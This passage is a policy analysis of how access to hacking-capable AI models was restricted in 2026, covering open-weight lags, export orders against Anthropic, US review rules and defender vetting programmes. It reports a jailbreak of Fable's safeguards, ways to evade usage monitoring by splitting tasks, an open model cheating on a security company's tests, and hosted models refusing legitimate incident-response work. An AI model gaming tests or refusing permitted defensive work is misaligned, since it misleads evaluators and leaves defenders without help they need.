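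A lag measures how long an open model took to reach an old score, so it doesn't show how far behind the model is today. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, so defenders with access to them still had better tools than an attacker using GLM-5.3. Scores can also overstate ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught the model cheating in the company's tests.

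An open model may also substitute for a closed one at some tasks but not others. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent at detecting a common type of flaw, but he thought no open model came close to Claude Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

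Adversaries may get a substitute sooner or later than the lag implies. A state that steals a model has it sooner, and a gang without the hardware to run an open model has it later, if at all. Still, the lag suggests that Commey's baseline is optimistic about hacking. If adversaries needed six months on average, λS would be 2, and a one-year window for defenders who need 4.8 months would succeed 55% of the time instead of 70%.

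Open releases also violate the assumption that each group finds substitutes independently, because skilled adversaries, defenders and casual misusers can all download a rival's weights on the day it publishes them. Suppose a rival always published exactly six months after a closed model appeared, and adversaries had no other substitute. The chance that defenders finished in time would then be 1 − e^(−2.5 × 0.5), or 71%, instead of 55%, because a release at a predictable time is easier to prepare for than one at an unpredictable time with the same average delay. But the release also gives casual misusers a substitute.

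### Kimi K3 and usable access

People may have access to a model through a hosted service before they can download its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately offered it as a hosted service, then published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. By Commey's count, OpenAI had taken 264 days to publish the largest GPT-2, while Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came with their weights on the day of the announcement.

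K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the file at roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. A large company or a government can manage that, but a small hospital can't. Renting access is easier, since Moonshot charged $3 for each million tokens a customer sent and $15 for each million the model produced, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. But the customer then depends again on a host that can monitor or refuse its requests. The licence also requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

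K3 also scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but it was not a substitute for them in hacking, at least when it came out. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3's hacking ability was far behind the frontier in a British test. Someone who judged K3 by its general scores might have lifted a restriction on hacking models too early.

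Defenders can also lose access to AI while responding to an attack. After the July attack on Hugging Face, its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the logs contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is one case with unnamed providers, so it can't show how often such refusals happen, but it shows that a defender can have an account with a leading developer and still lack a usable model.

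### Copying and theft

Skilled adversaries may not need to wait for an open release, because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation. *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that US threats against Chinese AI companies lack a factual basis. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, and Z.ai, its developer, did not respond to a request for comment.

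None of this proves that copying took place or shows how much time it saved. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. If so, one reason might be that hosted models refuse dangerous requests, which leaves a copier few dangerous answers to learn from. Safeguards would then slow the copying of the abilities that people most want to restrict, even if they did little to protect other abilities.

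Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would get the whole model, including whatever the safeguards blocked. Weights have leaked before, as Stable Diffusion's did, but known leaks are a poor guide to how often theft happens, since a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How fast defenders can patch

In hacking, defenders' speed depends largely on how quickly they can fix flaws, which AI has made much faster to find. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners to secure important software before such models spread. Mozilla shipped 14 months' worth of Firefox fixes in 30 days with the model's help, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This is the best evidence that a head start can provide real protection, but Mozilla has skilled engineers and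 can send updates directly to its users.

A software fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. The time between publishing a fix and installing it is called the patch gap. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos 21 fixes for the core of Windows. Mythos produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes and went on to build eight full attacks, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Organizations usually can't move that fast, because they have to check that a patch won't crash their systems and often have to shut machines down to install it.

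By October, attackers no longer needed a restricted model to do this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 was used to turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the victim's computer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the same approach failed against Google's Chrome. The experiment took place in an offline test environment, so it does not show that criminals are using the attack.

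Real attackers are fast too. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. We can't tell from those times whether the attackers used AI.

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes from a defender's first access to a model until the protection is in place, which is the number the defender-first calculation needs most. Counts of flaws found or fixes shipped don't measure this, because a hospital may never install the update. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-discovered flaws to the organizations that can fix them, but Commey points out that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed them. Even an average would hide large differences. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier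 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, the director of the safety group SaferAI, argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### Did the head start work?

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 offered a rough test of whether delay matters. In April, some commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that an open Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after its weights came out. After a wave of critical security flaws in October, he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

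His comparison has two weaknesses. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165, so the open model may have been slightly less capable. More importantly, Anthropic's partners had already had Mythos for more than four months when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. The calm in September could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that defenders had used their head start well. It could also mean that attackers were still learning to use the new model, or that their attacks had not yet come to light.

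Telling these explanations apart would require knowing who had early access, what they fixed, how soon the fixes reached users, and when attackers got something comparable. Commey wants developers to keep these records for every restricted release, because without them nobody can distinguish a real head start from privileged access that protected no one.

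## Whether those who control access can be held to account

Records of who got early access would help outsiders judge governments as well as developers. In 2026 the US government began to influence when American companies released their most capable models and which customers got them first. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders had few ways to learn them or get a decision changed.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

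President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about defending computer networks, but Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new AI models. The review was to work as follows:

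1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of hacking ability, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, decides whether a model passes the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
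4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers don't have to take part in the review. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission to release a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and that an unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory.

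The 30-day limit applies only to the time before the partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and can't reach a developer that declines to cooperate.

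The most important clause for accountability is Section 5(c), under which the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its officials. Executive orders usually contain such a clause, but this order also lets officials help decide who gets a valuable product early. A bank left off the list of partners can't use the order to challenge those officials in court.

The order also left older powers in place. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without an existing or new statute. But the Commerce Department already had an export control statute, which it used ten days after the order.

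### The Fable and Mythos order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for vetted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Techzine dates the order to 13 June, but the letter is dated 12 June.

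*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

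The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no analysis that an outsider could compare with the company's tests.

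The government also had a case. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

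The legal basis was weaker. Lutnick cited two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, whether Canadian or Russian. Anthropic's foreign customers also only sent prompts to the model over the internet and got answers; they never received the model itself. As Mayer Brown explains, the department had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

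The department might reply that a foreign company could copy the model by training on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the export rules, a company in the United States can show a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program without exporting the source code, even though an engineer could reconstruct that code with a lot of work. So the possibility of copying a model seems not to be enough to make access to it an export.

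On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later. Courts are a poor check on restrictions this short because judges often decline to rule on an order that no longer applies. US courts do make an exception for brief disputes that are likely to recur. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual judicial review.

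Lutnick had already relaxed the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he let more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos again. An annex to his letter listed them, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Benno Kass, a department spokesman, cited how quickly this happened as evidence of diligence. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

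Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to new models, computing power and help from its staff. A company that needs its product back has little bargaining power, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these concessions were necessary for safety.

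### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a release in advance. No law required OpenAI to agree. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the models to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web (2026), and shared the partners' names with the government.

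OpenAI complied unhappily, warning in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. TechCentral quotes Sam Altman as accepting the need for safety tests but adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then tested the models further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the partners. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."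 By the official's account, testing is voluntary and companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The executive order partly supports the official. Section 3(c) clarifies only that the order itself doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, although Axios describes the order as barring it. Altman's description of the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" also fits the government's account, and OpenAI's changes during the talks may have made GPT-5.6 safer.

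Critics reply that a company can hardly refuse a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to letting any president make such decisions alone and in secret. It has particular doubts about this president because the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after labelling it a supply chain risk.

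OpenAI's compliance can't settle the argument, because a company that wanted the tests would probably have behaved the same way as one that feared an export order. We would learn more if a developer refused a request, released its model and suffered no retaliation.

If officials grant no permission, as the White House says, they also make no formal decision that anyone can appeal. OpenAI can blame the government for a delay, the government can reply that OpenAI chose it, and a security firm left off the list has nobody to appeal to. This became a bigger problem in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cyber defence programmes. The White House still called participation voluntary.

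### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

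In August the White House previewed the unpublished AI review framework for a selected group that included some large companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies while everyone else has to guess the rules. The reported exemption for American open-weight models may cover many small developers, but they can't read it to find out its limits.

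CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. No one had reported its publication by early December, although six companies had by then agreed to hire external auditors under the separate White House Accord.

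### The federal testing centre

CAISI also tested Anthropic's safeguards for Fable, so both companies' releases depended partly on its work. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The $10 million would cover only a few of the high-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

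The centre also has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings that trouble the industry. Others hope the president's attention will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a centre with more money might run better tests but be less free to publish the results.

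The centre currently publishes nothing. Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The Associated Press contrasts the lack of public reports with road safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

### Five tests for a review

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government can reasonably check powerful models before release, but she is concerned about how it does so. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she proposes asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer the questions in this table.

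| Question | De Mooy's standard | The US review by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability, standard of evidence and procedure | Hacking ability above a secret threshold |
| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a legal power and give their basis | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; no public rule on what follows |
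| Who gets access? | Published criteria | More than 100 institutions for Mythos 5 and about 20 for GPT-5.6 in June; no published criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority | No enforceable rights under the order; little access to courts under export law |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress, prompt notice of restrictions | No framework and no test reports |

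A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Officials could publish a simple screen, such as an amount of computing power or a list of capabilities, and keep the detailed tests secret, as they did when they published key lengths for encryption. De Mooy doesn't ask them to publish the benchmark.

Anthropic could not have foreseen the June order from a published threshold, though, because the order followed a report of a jailbreak, not a benchmark score. A complete rule would also have to cover weaknesses that people find after release. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure.

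**How long a review lasts.** Both restrictions in June ended within 30 days, which counts in the government's favour. But nobody outside the government knew when the review period had started or what would happen when it ended. De Mooy would allow a review five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. If officials chose none of them in time, the developer could go ahead.

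An underfunded testing centre might then run out of time to test a dangerous model. De Mooy answers that officials could still stop the release by invoking a legal power and stating their basis. This puts the burden on the government, as the judges did in Bernstein's encryption case. But it works only if a suitable power exists, and export law is poorly suited to hosted models, so Congress would probably have to pass something like the pending FRONTIER Act.

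De Mooy thinks the list of organizations approved for access may be the most consequential part of the process, because companies on it can protect themselves first and build products on the best models. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It is unclear how many such organizations were on the June list, which included several Fortune 500 companies, according to Techzine.

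Officials can have good reasons to take part in the choice. Semafor reports that they worried about a Mythos partner's links to China, and an intelligence agency may know things about a customer that Anthropic doesn't. Officials could still act on such knowledge if the criteria were published, but a rejected hospital could see what it lacked, and favouritism would be easier to spot. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. The public might never find out if the rules were secret.

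Anthropic got its models back after weeks of intense talks with officials. Such talks are a kind of appeal, but they are open only to a company with the staff and contacts to manage them, and they are held with the same people who made the decision. De Mooy notes that companies in other regulated fields, such as medicines and aviation, can expect written reasons and a hearing before another authority.

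Most of what the public knows about the June restrictions comes from the companies and from leaks. Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter four days after he sent it, and reporters saw the second. Under De Mooy's proposal, if the reviewers failed to report, Congress or an inspector general (an official who investigates an agency from within) would have to be notified. If they kept failing, their authority would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

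### The bird flu papers

An earlier American gatekeeper, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, came closer to these standards. In 2011 two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to publish their results in Science and Nature, partly so that others could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the board for advice.

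In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, so the editors were free to ignore it, but they waited. In January 2012 the board's members explained their reasoning in both journals. They thought a pandemic caused by such a virus could be catastrophic, and that this risk outweighed the benefits of publishing the details.

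Other experts disagreed openly. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, most participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They had considered sharing the details only with approved scientists, a form of vetted access, but concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it secret. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It again gave its reasons: the revised papers did not seem to make misuse immediately possible, knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and international work on flu depends on sharing information. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

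The process had faults. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce a vote in favor of publication. The government also chose the board's members, and in 2014 it dismissed 11 of them. The reversal also does not prove that the second recommendation was right.

### What made the board answerable

Even so, outsiders could argue with the board in a way that they can't argue with the reviewers of AI models. They knew who sat on it, what it had recommended and why, and that a third of its members had disagreed in the vote on Fouchier's paper. The scientists could revise their papers and try again. The board also had to persuade the editors, who made the final decision and were free to reject its advice. Nobody could punish the board for a bad recommendation, so it was answerable but not fully accountable. But it did change its advice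 in response to criticism and new evidence, about 100 days after the government had announced the original recommendation.

AI reviewers could not copy all of this, because a six-month wait that is acceptable for a scientific paper may leave a frontier model out of date. But they could decide within 30 days and publish their reasons afterwards.

The board's members also defended their first recommendation at length without printing the dangerous details. De Mooy would similarly let the government classify specific technical findings about AI, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The table applies that distinction to the main things reviewers might want to hide.

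| Subject | What can reasonably stay secret | What outsiders still need |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The test tasks, so that developers can't train models to pass them | The kinds of ability that trigger a review |
| A model's results | Unpatched flaws, working attacks and trade secrets | The outcome, the time taken and the general reasons |
| Intelligence about attackers | Sources and methods | The legal power that officials used |
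| Approved partners | Perhaps their names, since thieves might target them | The criteria, the number of partners and how to apply |

The hardest disclosure decision is whether to publish the names of partners. Publishing them would expose favouritism, but it would also show a foreign spy agency where to look for access to a restricted model. One compromise would be to publish the criteria for choosing partners and give the full list to a congressional committee.

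Somebody outside the reviewing agencies should see the other secrets too, or nobody can tell whether the threshold is sensible. An inspector general, a judge, or a committee that handles classified material could do this. Congress is the most likely to try. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Their committees could subpoena the framework. The administration might resist, but the committees also control its budget.

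## How outsiders can be trusted with technology that can be misused

Even a fair and open gatekeeper has to decide who gets access. A hospital that wants a hacking model to test its own network may send the same application as a criminal who wants to break into that network. The gatekeeper can't read applicants' intentions, but it can check their identity, purpose, competence, security and conduct, and penalize those who break the rules.

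### What each check can catch

Banks must verify their customers' identities before opening an account, a practice known as "know your customer". AI companies now do something similar for users who want fewer safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual needs a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks can expose a false name or a nonexistent company, but not a real engineer with a clean record who plans to sell what she finds, and they can't stop her from lending her account to someone else.

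To judge an applicant's purpose, a gatekeeper asks what the work is and looks for someone to vouch for it. A company that applies on behalf of its staff vouches for them and has its own reputation to protect. Anthropic also asks in-house red teams, which simulate attacks on their own organization, to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. But the same attack code works on the tester's own server and on a stranger's, so the gatekeeper often can't tell whether the stated purpose is the real one. The purpose can also change after approval.

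Competence is easier to document than honesty. An applicant can show a professional certificate, public credit for discovering a flaw, or a past test report with the client's secrets removed. Requiring such evidence makes accidents like crashing a hospital's network during a test less likely. But it doesn't show that the applicant is honest, and a professional criminal may be more skilled than a well-meaning beginner.

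An honest user can still lose control of an account, so developers ask for security measures such as sign-in methods that a fake login page can't capture, employer-controlled computers, and limits on which internet addresses can connect. Mostly, applicants themselves attest that these measures are in place. The measures work well against stolen passwords, but much less well against a dishonest employee or an attacker who already controls an approved user's computer.

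Once people have access, the developer can log what they do, have software flag suspicious requests, and have staff review the flags. A careful attacker can evade this monitoring by splitting the task into steps that each look like ordinary defensive work, or by using a different model for the most suspicious step.

Finally, the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules, sue for breach of contract, or go to the police. Cutting off access doesn't take back an attack program that the user has already saved. Lawsuits deter people who have money and a reputation to lose and who live where a court can reach them, but they will do little to deter a foreign intelligence agency.

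### Matching access to defenders

Vetting usually starts with the harm an applicant might do. An approach called differential access also considers how much protection the applicant could provide, and tries to distribute AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The developer assesses what a model can do for each side and picks a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used software. It then rates possible users on how securely they could handle the model and how much other people depend on them. Based on these assessments, it chooses one of three approaches to access.

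| Approach | Suitable for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Early access and funding for many companies that build security tools for power or water systems |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Attack-writing tools for many vetted security researchers, with monitoring |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | The operator keeps the model and uses it to test other organizations' defences for them |

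The two ratings can conflict. Many people depend on a hospital, but it may have old computers and a tiny security staff. Since riskier models generally go to users with better security, the hospital could miss out on the model that would protect it most. The last example in the table avoids this problem by giving the hospital the findings without access to the model. A developer can also give priority to security companies and software suppliers, whose work protects many hospitals at once. Early access helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute for the model.

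*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from the AI system and sets the conditions for using it. It has three tiers:

1. *AI for Learning* covers deliberately limited systems for education. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
2. *AI for Exploration* covers stronger systems for research and business. Users register, and the controls tighten as capability rises.
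3. *Full-Scale Frontier AI* covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organizations may use them, somebody logs every use, and the weights stay private.

Four measures determine a system's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes would be in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates. Independence has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. The top two levels push a system toward the third tier even if its capability alone would put it in the second.

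Taking the highest result makes it hard to get a dangerous system into a low tier by calling it educational. It also puts some weak systems in a higher tier than their abilities alone would. Suppose a small water company uses a modest model to help run its pumps. The model's abilities might put it in the second tier, but its use in critical infrastructure would put it in the third, so the company would face the same kind of vetting as the user of a frontier model.

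### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a form of managed access for defenders on whom many others depend. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source software and to test their systems' defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

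In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, which each had to meet its security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included companies in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Anthropic chose the organizations after working with the US government, whose approval it reportedly needed for later additions.

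*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed where the model was by using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and the access of one member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had apparently not used Mythos for attacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems.

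If the report is right, vetting the partners more strictly would not have helped, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The group also kept its access for two weeks despite the monitoring. But it had reached only a hosted model, not the weights, so Anthropic could cut the group off after finding out.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 3,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is about 2.5% for one organization with 25 users, but over 99% for 200 organizations of that size, which have 5,000 users in total. Limiting the number of users at each organization therefore achieves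 little if the number of organizations keeps growing.

The project's partners also reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 partners answered.

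Fixing the flaws has been slower. Punto Informatico counts more than 9,300 patches so far, or about seven for every 100 flaws that the partners and Anthropic found. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher. But Anthropic (2026) concluded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### From a chosen group to open applications

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme that any security team can apply to join. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most hacking-related work, including some legitimate work. The programme loosens those blocks in three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of systems such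 as power grids and flight controls. Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access.

To measure how much the tiers change what a user can do, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges and five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
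|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A dishonest user with Defense Access would still run into safeguards most of the time. One with Red Team Access would not run into them on these challenges, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Protection in the Red Team tier therefore depends much more on vetting and monitoring, so it makes sense that Anthropic asks those applicants for more evidence.

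An in-house red team needs proof that its employer has a real security programme, such as a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. Testing firms can instead cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI vets security users through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue for defence and Red for authorized attacks. If a user without approval asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, they may get only a tool that detects the flaw, while an approved user may get the demonstration. Red also gives access to models that OpenAI built for hacking, though the most advanced, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

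OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor resembles differential access. Using it makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it favours a large software company over a clinic that protects only its own patients.

An organization fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-checking company that Anthropic also uses, verifies that it is a real business. OpenAI then makes its own "eligibility and suitability checks", according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Botcrawl reported in April that OpenAI aimed to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

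The table compares the current rules of the two programmes.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Defense: organizations and individuals. Higher tiers: organizations only | Blue: organizations and individual adults. Red: organizations only |
| Who decides | Anthropic, together with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI |
| Users per organization | No set limit for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | The staff or projects that OpenAI approves |
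| Work for customers | Only with separate approval | Not allowed, except through a partner programme |
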